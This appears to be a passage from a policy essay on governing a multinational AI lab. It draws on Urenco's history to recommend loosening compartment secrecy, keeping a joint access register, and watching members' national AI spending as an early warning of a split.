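Mixed teams tend to fail because they have too many restrictions. When compartment holders spend more than a day a week answering questions, or engineers keep asking for exceptions for their AI agents, the lab should open its least valuable compartment to the whole team. If five compartments in a row include no one from a particular country, this is unlikely to be chance, and the lab should review how it picks people before adding a seat for that country.

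Late reports of security incidents are more serious, as the Dutch delay over Khan suggests. The first remedy is a joint register that every member can inspect, listing everyone with access, including subcontractors' staff. A member that refuses to update its part should lose access to new secrets until it does.

A change in how members spend their money may be the earliest warning of a split. Urenco's partners moved in steps from equal investment in each plant to 90% national ownership, and ended up with three companies under one name. An AI lab can track the share of each member's public AI spending that goes to the joint project. If a member's share falls two years running, the others should find out what its national programme provides that the lab does not, and offer to take the programme over on terms like Almelo's four-month rule. Urenco did reunite, but only in 1993, almost 20 years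 after its partners had agreed to develop their centrifuges separately.
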